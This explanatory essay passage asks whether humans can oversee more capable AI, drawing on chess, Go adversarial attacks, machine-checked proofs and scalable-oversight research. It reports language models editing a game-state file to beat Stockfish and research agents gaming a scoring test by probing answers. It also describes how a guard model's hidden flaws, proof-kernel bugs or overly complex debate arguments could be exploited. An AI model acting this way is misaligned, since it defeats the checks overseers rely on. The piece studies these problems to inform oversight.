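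According to ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Frederic Friedel, who co-founded the chess company, has suggested that an essentially unbeatable machine would be rated about 4000 on the human scale. Carlsen's peak rating is about 1,100 points below that, but still much nearer to it than to a beginner's rating. Vinding's claim would fail only if perfect play were rated above about 5,460, and nothing in the current ratings suggests that.

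His claim is therefore probably right about chess, but a player rated 700 points below the program would still lose nearly every game, and a gap of 1,100 points would reduce the player's expected score to less than 0.2 per cent. Chess also has a limit because nobody can play better than perfectly, and most experts think that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Research, business and war may have no limit so close to human ability.

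In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11 could play level with the human champion using a thousandth of the champion's time. If the champion had two hours for a game, the program would need about seven seconds.

### Predicting the result without the moves

A club player playing Stockfish can be almost certain of losing without knowing how it will happen. If the player could predict all of Stockfish's moves, they could play the same moves and be just as strong, so a weaker player must fail to predict at least some of them.

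The winner is easier to predict than the moves because many different sequences of moves lead to the same result. Suppose the stronger side has three equally good winning moves at every turn. A spectator who knows this has one chance in three of guessing the next move and one chance in 59,049 of guessing ten in a row, but can still be confident about who will win. Eliezer Yudkowsky has used this argument to explain why he expects people to lose a conflict with a superintelligence even though he can't say what it would do.

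Such a forecast requires knowing both how able the stronger side is and what it is trying to achieve. In a variant called antichess, the first player to lose all their pieces wins. A spectator who mistook an antichess program for an ordinary chess program would confidently predict the wrong result. Developers could make the same mistake about an AI system whose goals they cannot yet read, and it would be harder to notice.

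The forecast also leaves out everything that does not affect the goal. Stockfish's rating is good evidence that it will beat the club player, but not that it will still have its queen at the end. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants to win, but people who delegate real tasks usually care how the work gets done. In Russell's example, the catalyst restored the oceans but used up the oxygen. Knowing that a system will succeed is therefore not enough to control it.

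### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Weaker players can understand some of a stronger player's moves afterwards. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700.

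The search took several steps:

1. The researchers compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that separated the two. They treated each such direction as a possible concept.
2. They kept only the concepts that contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games.
3. They tried to teach each concept to another AI system that did not have it, and discarded those that did not help that system choose moves.
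4. They found chess positions that illustrated the remaining concepts and turned them into puzzles.

Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers reported percentages, which correspond to these numbers:

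| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the grandmasters improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn's new position weakened the black king enough for White to give up the queen later in one line, so the extra bishop move was not a waste of time. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing the calculations. This player had solved none of the four puzzles on the concept beforehand, and then solved two of four new ones.

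Another concept involved gaining space on the board instead of winning back a lost pawn. The grandmaster who studied it found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but missed it in a later one. Participants sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, perhaps because they trusted familiar principles more.

The improvement was measured on 52 answers with no comparison group, so it might partly reflect practice or easier puzzles. A more important limitation is that Schut and colleagues removed concepts they could not teach to another AI system, so their results can't show how many of AlphaZero's ideas are beyond human players. Some endgames look less teachable. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, and some of the wins take more than 500 moves, including long stretches where grandmasters can see no plan.

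The experiment modestly supports the view that people can understand a superior system's ideas given a good explanation, but the conditions were favourable. The students were among the best players in the world, nothing in AlphaZero's training rewarded misleading them, and nobody had to act before the lesson was over. Even then, they missed more than half of its moves. They might have done better at judging moves the program had already proposed, since checking a move is usually easier than finding one.

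### Advice from people who may be lying

An overseer may also have to act on advice from someone who wants the plan to fail. A game called Deception Chess tests this with human advisers. In *Deception chess*, a call for participants, LordWilmgaddark explained that an inexperienced player faces a medium-strength program with help from three stronger players, two of whom secretly try to make the player lose. The player is meant to represent a researcher who has to tell good advice from bad when using a possibly malicious AI system.

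For the first game, the organiser roughly estimated the ratings at 850 points for the player, 1250 for the program and 1550 for the advisers. The player could have expected to score about 9 per cent without help, but won with the help of two and a half hours of discussion in an online chat.

The player won, but not by identifying the liars. At the end, after one liar had confessed, the player thought there was a 70 per cent chance that the other liar was the honest adviser. The liars had recommended good moves early on to gain trust, and one of them talked the player out of a queen move that the honest adviser had suggested by mistake. Later the honest adviser proposed giving up a pawn to reach a winning endgame, and everyone rejected the idea because it looked like a trap.

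The second player was new to chess and lost. The advisers had ratings of about 1900 on a popular chess website, where the program's official rating was 1400. At the decisive moment, one of the liars recommended capturing a rook. The honest adviser insisted this was a terrible blunder, but time was running short and the player took the rook, losing the queen as a result. Afterwards the player was sure that the adviser who had recommended the capture was lying, but had not realised that a second adviser was lying too.

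The advisers in that game could hardly discuss more than a move or two ahead, because the player could not follow longer lines and sometimes misread the notation. They argued instead from general principles, which a dishonest adviser can cite as easily as an honest one. In chess, the right move often depends on details that these principles leave out.

The organiser ran only these two games, which differed in too many ways to show that the wider gap caused the defeat. They do illustrate how little control formal authority may give. Both players had the final say on every move, like the tax adviser's client, and the second used it to make the losing capture. The first game is somewhat encouraging because the player benefited from honest objections without knowing whom to trust. But the rules guaranteed one honest adviser, and people who consult several AI systems have no such guarantee.

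### The hidden weakness in Go programs

A system can be far better than people at a task and still make mistakes that a beginner would avoid. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed this with KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Go players take turns placing stones on a board and capture a group by filling all the empty points next to it.

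The researchers trained an attacking program by rewarding it for beating a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could see how KataGo's network would respond to any position. The first version tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The researchers then restricted when KataGo could pass, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

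Training a new attacker against the protected version exposed a different weakness. This attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often recognised the danger only one move before the capture. Letting it examine more positions before each move helped, but not enough:

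| Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search ahead | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than any human when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

The attacker plays Go badly and loses even to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo in 97 per cent of games. No single rating can express both results. That win rate would put the attacker more than 600 Elo points above KataGo, which is far above the best professionals, who are far above the amateurs who beat the attacker. The results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, so even within one game, "stronger" does not always put players in a single order.

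Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player and one of the paper's authors, learned the trick by studying the attacking program's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose with against anyone. Other people used the same trick against several other leading programs. The attacking program was much less successful against other programs, winning only 6 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo.

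KataGo's developers tried to remove the weakness by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the trick was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 per cent of its games against the improved KataGo, which was examining 4,096 positions per move. The developers continued their work, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65 per cent of its games against a version from December 2023. The developers then added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training, but a different attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. In this attack the inside of the ring had a different shape, but a human would still have found the right reply easily.

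These defences made attacks harder to carry out, and Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might eventually make them impractical. So far, though, fixing the known examples has not removed the underlying weakness.

So a less capable player can beat a far more capable one, but the researchers had advantages that overseers may lack. Players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, no one had exploited these flaws. Finding the ring trick took the equivalent of more than 2,000 days on a powerful processor. KataGo also did not change during the attack, whereas a system that could recognise an attack and adapt might soon fix the weakness. Beating a program is also easier than controlling it, since the trick makes KataGo lose but cannot make it do anything useful.

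The result is more worrying for companies that plan to use one AI system to guard another. The guard may perform very well in ordinary tests and still have a flaw that the other system could learn to exploit, even if that system were less capable overall.

### How much extra material people need

People can start with more pieces than the program instead of looking for a flaw in it. Chess players call this playing at odds. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design, has versions that start without a knight, a rook or the queen. The project's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes a special network that its developers trained for such games.

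Hikaru Nakamura lost a match of fast games to the chess program Leela by 14 to 2, even though he had an extra knight. He also lost by 9.5 to 4.5 with an extra rook, Larry Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Kaufman is a grandmaster who helps run the programs that play at these odds. In *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, he recalls a forum discussion about a decade earlier in which most participants concluded that no program would ever be able to give a knight to any human in the world and win a match of rapid games. Nakamura is one of the strongest players in the world. In December 2026 he was only 12 points behind Carlsen, who still led the rankings with 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026).

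People do better when they have more time. In November 2025, strong players in Jerusalem played Leela with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved quickly and played many games at once. In the 31 games where the human started with an extra rook, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, scoring 71 per cent. The opponents' average rating was 2166, and by Elo's formula that score puts Leela about 155 points higher, at about 2321. In fast games at the same odds, it had performed at 2909 against some of the world's best players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) concludes that the longer games were worth about 600 points to the humans.

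The table gives rough estimates of how strong a person must be to score half the points:

| Human's advantage | Speed | Rating needed for an even score |
|---|---|---|
| Extra knight | Slow | About 2600, a strong grandmaster |
| Extra rook | Slow | About 2400, an international master |
| Extra queen | Fast | Close to international master |
| Extra queen, but one knight fewer | Fast | About 2580 |

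The last figure may be too low. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player who could win a series of fast games against Leela when it had given up its queen for the opponent's knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only the American grandmaster Jeffery Xiong came out ahead, by 20 to 14.

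Leela recovers from these deficits by making the game difficult. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler says that at odds, creating and maintaining tension matters much more than playing the best moves, and that the program often has to accept an even worse position to get winning chances. The people who won in Jerusalem simplified the game until their extra material decided it. They also had to play almost perfectly. Every winner scored at least 97 per cent on a computer's measure of accuracy, while some players lost despite scoring more than 90 per cent.

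Handicap games are some of the clearest evidence that resources can make up for a lack of ability, as Narayanan and Kapoor's plan to limit the power of AI systems requires. They also suggest giving overseers plenty of time and keeping the situation simple enough for them to use their advantage. But experts' early guesses about how large an advantage people needed were much too low, and it took a great many games to find out. People who underestimated a superintelligence might not get to try again with a bigger advantage, as chess players can after a loss.

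Leela also cannot undo its handicap. Both sides can see the whole board, and no legal move restores a missing rook. A more general system may have other options. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, asked language models to win against Stockfish and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. Some, including OpenAI's o1-preview, edited the file that stored the position to give themselves a winning one.

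## Mathematical proofs found by AI and checked by machine

Mathematics is the clearest case of people relying safely on results they could not have found. A written proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, whereas a chess player often has no quick way to check a program's move. In 2026 AI systems proved many theorems that people had tried and failed to prove, and mathematicians accepted some of them before anyone understood the arguments.

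### Why checking can be easier than finding

Someone who wants to split 8051 into two smaller factors can try dividing it by each prime number in turn. The first 22 primes fail, and the 23rd shows that 8051 = 83 × 97. A cleverer person might notice that 8051 = 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7), and find the factors at once. Either way, checking the answer takes one multiplication, as it would if the answer came from a lucky guess or a superintelligence.

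The difference grows with the size of the number. If a 600-digit number has two prime factors of 300 digits each, trying every prime would take more than 10²⁹⁶ divisions, but a laptop can multiply the two factors in far less than a second. Faster methods of finding factors exist, but the security of much internet traffic has long depended on these also being too slow.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a short piece of evidence, like the factors of 8051, lets a computer quickly confirm a "yes". A problem is NP-hard if a fast way to solve it would also give a fast way to solve everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such fast method exists, though nobody has proved it. Some claims seem to have no short evidence. For example, as far as anyone knows, the only general way to show that a player can force a win from a complicated chess position is to work through the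 enormous tree of replies.

### Catching a wrong answer with coin tosses

A checker can sometimes catch errors in a long calculation without repeating it. To multiply two grids of numbers, called matrices A and B, a computer multiplies the matching entries of each row of A and each column of B, then adds the results. If both matrices have 10,000 rows and columns, the standard method takes a trillion multiplications.

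Suppose an untrusted machine claims that the product AB is C. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published this test:

1. Toss a coin for each entry of a column r, writing 0 for heads and 1 for tails.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. If the two results differ, C is wrong. If they agree, repeat the test with new coin tosses.

Each round takes about 300 million multiplications, so twenty rounds take less than 1 per cent of the work of multiplying A by B.

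For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the machine gives the last entry as 51.

| r | A times Br | C times r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |

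The test catches any wrong product at least half the time. If C is wrong, then AB − C has a nonzero entry d. The test misses the error only if multiplying the row containing d by r gives zero. The result is s + d if the coin for d shows tails and s if it shows heads, where s comes from the other entries in the row. Once the other coins have been tossed, s is fixed. Since s and s + d differ, at most one of them is zero, so at least one of the two outcomes for d's coin reveals the error. A wrong answer therefore passes twenty rounds with a probability of at most 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

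This argument does not depend on how the machine chose its wrong answer. A superintelligence trying to fool the test would do no better than a broken calculator, unless it could predict or influence the coin tosses. For example, if it knew that r would be (1, 0), it could put any numbers in the second column of C.

A machine that submitted a million wrong answers might well get one past twenty rounds of checking, but sixty rounds would cut its chance of any success to less than one in a trillion. Each new set of coin tosses is independent of the last, unlike backup generators, which can all fail in the same flood.

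### Questioning a much stronger prover

Freivalds' test requires no questions, but a weak checker, called the verifier, can confirm much harder claims by questioning an untrusted prover of unlimited ability. In such an interactive proof, an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability, and any prover has only a low probability of convincing it of a false one.

Let g(x, y) = xy + 2x + y. Adding up its values for the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1 gives 0 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, but a dishonest prover claims that the total is 8. The verifier can expose the lie without doing the sum:

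1. It asks for a formula for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The true formula is 5x + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 7. The prover has to give a formula whose values add up to 8, such as 6x + 1.
2. It picks a random value for x, say 10. The prover's formula gives 61, which commits the prover to the false claim that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 61.
3. It asks for a formula for g(10, y). The true one is 11y + 20, but the prover needs values that add up to 61 and gives 11y + 25.
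4. It picks a random value for y, say 7, and works out g(10, 7) itself. The answer is 97, but the prover's formula gives 102.

Each formula describes a straight line, and two different straight lines cross at most once. If the verifier picks one of a million numbers at random, a false formula has at most one chance in a million of matching the true one at that number. A similar function with 60 variables would have about a billion billion cases to add up. The verifier would need only 60 rounds of questions and one calculation of g, and the chance of missing a false claim would be at most 60 in a million.

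Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed this method, and in 1990 Adi Shamir extended it to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Interactive proofs cannot go beyond this class, so computer scientists write the result as IP = PSPACE. The class includes deciding who wins a board game with a limited number of moves, so a prover that had worked out every line of play could convince a verifier that had time to check very few of them. The result helped inspire proposals to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

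The theorem assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, which no real system has. Even a superintelligence might be unable to compute the answers to the verifier's questions about a plan with sixty turns. The verifier also needs an exact statement of the rules, and the proof shows who wins but not why.

### How Lean checks a proof

Most theorems are not calculations, so checking them requires a way to check reasoning. Mathematicians use programs called proof assistants, which test every step of a proof written as computer code. As Asterisk's *automating math* explains, a program of this kind can confirm a proof but does not by itself find one. Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura began developing in 2013, works like this:

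1. Someone writes the definitions and the exact statement of the theorem.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof, often using small programs called tactics that fill in routine steps.
3. Lean expands the proof into a very simple language that leaves nothing out.
4. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that each step follows one of a fixed set of rules, and accepts or rejects the whole proof.

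Lean treats a proof as an object that must match the statement it proves. For instance, a proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. When someone applies that function, Lean's kernel only has to check that the input is a proof of P. The kernel verifies a proof with millions of steps by making a great many checks as simple as this one.

If the kernel works, it will reject a faulty proof even if the tactics contain bugs or the AI system is trying to mislead people. So people need to trust only the kernel, which is a few thousand lines of code, and can leave the rest of Lean and the AI system unexamined. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, has 1.9 million lines, and according to the essay *Artificial Intelligence*, no single person understands all of it or needs to.

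A dishonest proof could still assume what it is supposed to prove by adding it as an axiom. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, a tool called Comparator guards against this by accepting only axioms on an approved list. It can also run the proof through a second, independently written kernel.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of mathematical problems, all from an unreleased AI model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result used on average about as much computing as three hours of thinking by its ChatGPT Pro service. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and about half the manuscripts were unverified at release, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). The manuscript proving the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed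 in 2002, came with a Lean proof.

The conjecture concerns puzzles like this one. A, B and C are each a number from 0 to 4, and counting wraps around from 4 to 0. B must be one more than A, C must be two more than B, and C must be four more than A. The first two rules make C three more than A, so it is impossible to satisfy all three, though satisfying two is easy. The puzzles are called "unique" because each number in a rule determines the other.

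We can easily check whether all the rules in such a puzzle can hold together by trying values for one number, working out the others from the rules, and seeing whether they clash. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard when a few rules are allowed to fail. If the numbers can take enough different values, it would be NP-hard to tell puzzles where 99 per cent of the rules can hold together from puzzles where no more than 1 per cent can. The conjecture also covers percentages even closer to 100 and 0.

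Computer scientists cared about this because they had shown that many other results would follow from it. One concerns Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum. If Khot was right, guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard, so probably no fast method can do it.

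Rumours of the proof reached Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the conjecture, on 11 September. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that he first took them for a joke, and that three computer scientists then hurried to publish a milestone result of their own. The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that "we're pretty sure that it's a proof" because of the Lean certificate. He added that people apparently still understood almost none of the newly released proofs.

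Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards proving the conjecture. In messages from the night of the release, quoted by Aaronson, she called the paper so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help". She asked another OpenAI model, Astra, what one crucial component was supposed to guarantee, and it assembled the answer from claims scattered through the paper. Within hours she could tell that the component was new and resembled neither of the standard constructions, but she could not yet explain why it worked. She suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

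Later that month, Xie (2026) gave a fuller description in *What the Machine Invented*, which surveyed 38 of the 372 groups of problems. Proofs in this area encode answers so that a small random change, called noise, hardly ever affects an honest answer but exposes a dishonest one. In 2018 Boaz Barak and two colleagues proposed more complicated tests for this purpose but could not combine them with the rest of a proof. The AI model kept the simpler test and changed the noise, so that a theorem Khot, Minzer and Muli Safra had already proved could complete the proof. A summary of the model's reasoning shows that it had been working on a different question and took up the conjecture as a step towards answering it.

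Xie had AI do the first reading of each group of papers, so even this explanation depended partly on AI. A mistake in the explanation would not affect the theorem, because Lean's kernel had checked the proof itself. Computer scientists could also use the theorem before they understood the proof, since researchers had already spent two decades working out what followed from it. A theorem's statement works as an interface, because people who build on the theorem have to know exactly what it establishes but don't have to understand the proof.

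Readers had less to rely on when a result had no formal proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error. The error broke the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a guide on Lance Fortnow's website, quotes OpenAI's warning that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

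### Understanding the proofs afterwards

Mathematicians have caught up quickly with some AI results, so a proof that nobody understands at first can still lead to one that people understand. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. AI work also settled the Komlós conjecture, a problem about balancing sums of vectors. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (Hollom, 2026) then gently explained an elementary proof, giving the reasons for each idea as well as the formal steps.

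Authors may also publish proofs before they understand them. Turturean (2026) discloses in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* that AI models produced the mathematics and the first draft of the paper. Lean's kernel checked the main theorem, and Turturean edited the draft and took responsibility for its correctness. The kernel's check makes that responsibility easier to accept, but it does not explain why the proof works.

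STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for its 2027 meeting, partly in response to papers whose authors may not understand them. Every submission must include a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

A video shows whether an author can explain a proof coherently, though someone could rehearse an explanation that AI had written. Lean checks whether the proof is valid, even if no author can explain it. AGMAI, the independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on its release, says its concern is the long-term prospects for deep human understanding of mathematics. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops on understanding major AI results.

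### What a proof checker leaves to people

Someone has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If the person who types it into Lean leaves out the word "positive", then a = 0 and b = c = 1 is a counterexample, and the kernel will correctly accept a one-line disproof of the wrong statement.

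A formal statement of the Unique Games Conjecture could go wrong more subtly, by letting the set of values that each number can take grow as the puzzles get longer, which would make the theorem weaker. Xie reports that the formal statement correctly keeps the set the same size. Reading such a statement takes expertise, but far less work than reading the proof. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, when OpenAI released ten earlier results in August 2026, a reader who trusted the kernel had to check twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. The release listed their review status as "agent-reviewed", so AI had done that checking so far.

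SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that a mathematician has to judge whether a result matters. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The mathematician who runs the website listing these problems replied that the model had found existing solutions in published papers. A proof checker's kernel would have accepted those solutions even though they were not new.

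Kernels can have bugs too. Developers have found some in several proof assistants, and an AI system trying to get a false theorem accepted might search for more. Running independent kernels makes this harder, because a false proof would have to exploit a flaw in each of them. According to Lean's website, a public benchmark for comparing such kernels went live in 2026. But people do not always run a second kernel. Xie found it switched off in the checking tool's settings for another of OpenAI's proofs, which shows that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. Compiling a Lean file can also run programs inside it, so anyone who receives a proof from a hostile system should check it on an isolated computer.

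Most of what people want from an AI system has no formal specification, and this is the largest gap. Engineers can write down exactly what it means for a payroll program never to pay anyone twice, but nobody can do the same for "this plan is good for people". They could require that a catalyst not affect the oxygen in the air, but only if they thought of oxygen beforehand. A proof about a plan would also rest on a description of the world, and the kernel cannot check whether that description is accurate. Even a correct theorem may do harm. For example, a very fast method of factoring numbers would be easy to check on numbers like 8051, but anyone could use it to read other people's encrypted messages.

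### Can anyone prove that a program is safe?

Some researchers go further and argue that computer science rules out proofs of safety. They start from Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program would ever do some particular harm, such as deleting all the files on a computer. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P in a sealed part of the computer, where P cannot delete anything, and then deletes all the files if P stops. The new program does harm exactly when P stops, so the checker could determine whether P stops, for every P, which Turing showed to be impossible.

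In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, except when the answer is the same for all programs. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They concluded that no procedure can always tell whether a superintelligence would harm people, so none can guarantee containment by stopping only the harmful programs.

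The proof is sound, but it applies to a checker that must give the right answer for every possible program. People can instead use a checker that rejects any program it cannot verify. The Linux operating system, for example, lets users add small programs to its core only if a built-in checker can verify that they will finish and use only the memory they are allowed to. The checker rejects some harmless programs because it cannot verify them, and programmers then have to rewrite them.

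Engineers can also write a program with its proof in mind. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a machine-checked proof that the core of an operating system called seL4, about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years. AI could greatly reduce the work such proofs require. The Lean certificate for OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, has about 230,000 lines, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. An overseer could ask a much more capable system for a program and a proof that it meets its specification, and run the program only if the proof checker's kernel accepts the proof.

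Roman Yampolskiy, who collected many arguments that superintelligence is uncontrollable, does not think verified programs solve the problem. He argues that every checker needs another checker, so people can become more confident but never certain. He also expects a system that makes an enormous number of decisions to run into even very rare errors. And a superintelligence that learns and rewrites itself would soon differ from the program people verified.

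His point about certainty is true, but it applies equally to bridges and aircraft, and Freivalds' test shows how small the remaining doubt can become. Rare errors add up when each decision carries its own small risk. A proof like the one for the adder covers every input at once, so making more decisions adds no risk unless the proof or one of its assumptions is wrong. Developers could handle self-modification by requiring a new proof before each new version runs, which is close to Aguirre's condition for a controlled superintelligence. This works only if the system cannot run a version they have not approved.

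Yampolskiy's case is harder to answer for the systems that companies build. Small trained networks can be verified. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of experimental networks for keeping drones from colliding, including that one network would advise a strong right turn if another aircraft was close and approaching from the left. Each network had 300 artificial neurons. Large language models have billions of weights, and nobody knows how to state "never helps anyone do serious harm" as exactly as an instruction to turn right.

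## Experiments in which weaker overseers judge stronger AI models

Developers depend on judgement where they cannot get a proof. Training that rewards the answers people rate highly becomes unreliable once people can no longer tell which answer is better. Researchers call the problem of supervising a model in that situation "scalable oversight".

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported an encouraging early experiment in which people answered test questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it. Later experiments used wider gaps in ability or gave the stronger model a reason to mislead.

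### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small AI model. Their procedure at OpenAI had three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers, then used it to label new examples. Many of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained a much larger model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers. Its score served as the ceiling, the best result they could expect.

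They measured success by the share of the gap that the larger model recovered:

share recovered = (result − weak)/(ceiling − weak).

If the small model scores 60, the larger model trained on its labels scores 70, and the ceiling is 80, the share is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60), or one half. A share of zero means the larger model did no better than its supervisor.

The larger student model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a great deal from text, so the teacher's labels only have to show it which task to do. The student may also copy the teacher's mistakes, especially when they follow a pattern that is easy to learn.

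The larger models nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Often more than half for the largest models |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, more than 40% when the gap was small |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and hardly ever more than 20% |

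On the language questions, the researchers improved the result by rewarding the larger model for confidence in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the typical share rose from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. No method worked this well on every task.

The poor result on people's preferences is the most worrying, because developers use models of this kind to train chatbots. On that task, when the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it picked up more of the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the peak would have helped, but the researchers could find the peak only by looking at the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, also warns against training the student for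 too long. It traces the main limits to the training objective and to the weak model, which must be accurate and have confidence that matches how often it is right.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving the problem to nine AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude. Two of the human researchers had spent a week tuning four earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and had recovered 23 per cent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 per cent in five days, for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding questions not used to develop it.

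The 97 per cent figure probably overstates how well the method works in general. Both models were small, and the agents could submit answers for scoring without limit, so they could keep whatever happened to suit the test. When the researchers tried one of the agents' other leading methods on a full-sized Claude model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The agents also cheated. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to find out which answer was correct. On the coding questions, some ran the programs they were supposed to judge. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and new ones appeared after the researchers patched the test. The researchers could still recognise the tricks afterwards and check the methods on fresh data, so in this case human overseers had a safeguard that didn't depend on predicting every trick.

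### How a debate is supposed to work

Developers who use weak-to-strong training expect the overseer to make mistakes and hope that the stronger model will not copy them. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to help the overseer make fewer mistakes. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and each tries to expose errors in the other's case. A person or a weaker AI model reads the exchange and picks a winner. If developers use debate for training, they reward the winner.

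Supporters of debate hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Suppose one debater falsely claims that a bridge is safe. Its opponent can point to one cracked beam for the judge to inspect, without explaining the whole design. Interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a much stronger prover, give this hope some mathematical support.

But the opponent has to be able to find the error. In 2020 the AI researcher Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater could avoid exposure by making an argument too complicated for anyone to locate the error. For example, an argument might have 100 steps, one of them false. The opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong but not which step is false. If the judge checks a step at random, it will be sound 99 times out of 100, and the dishonest debater will look reliable.

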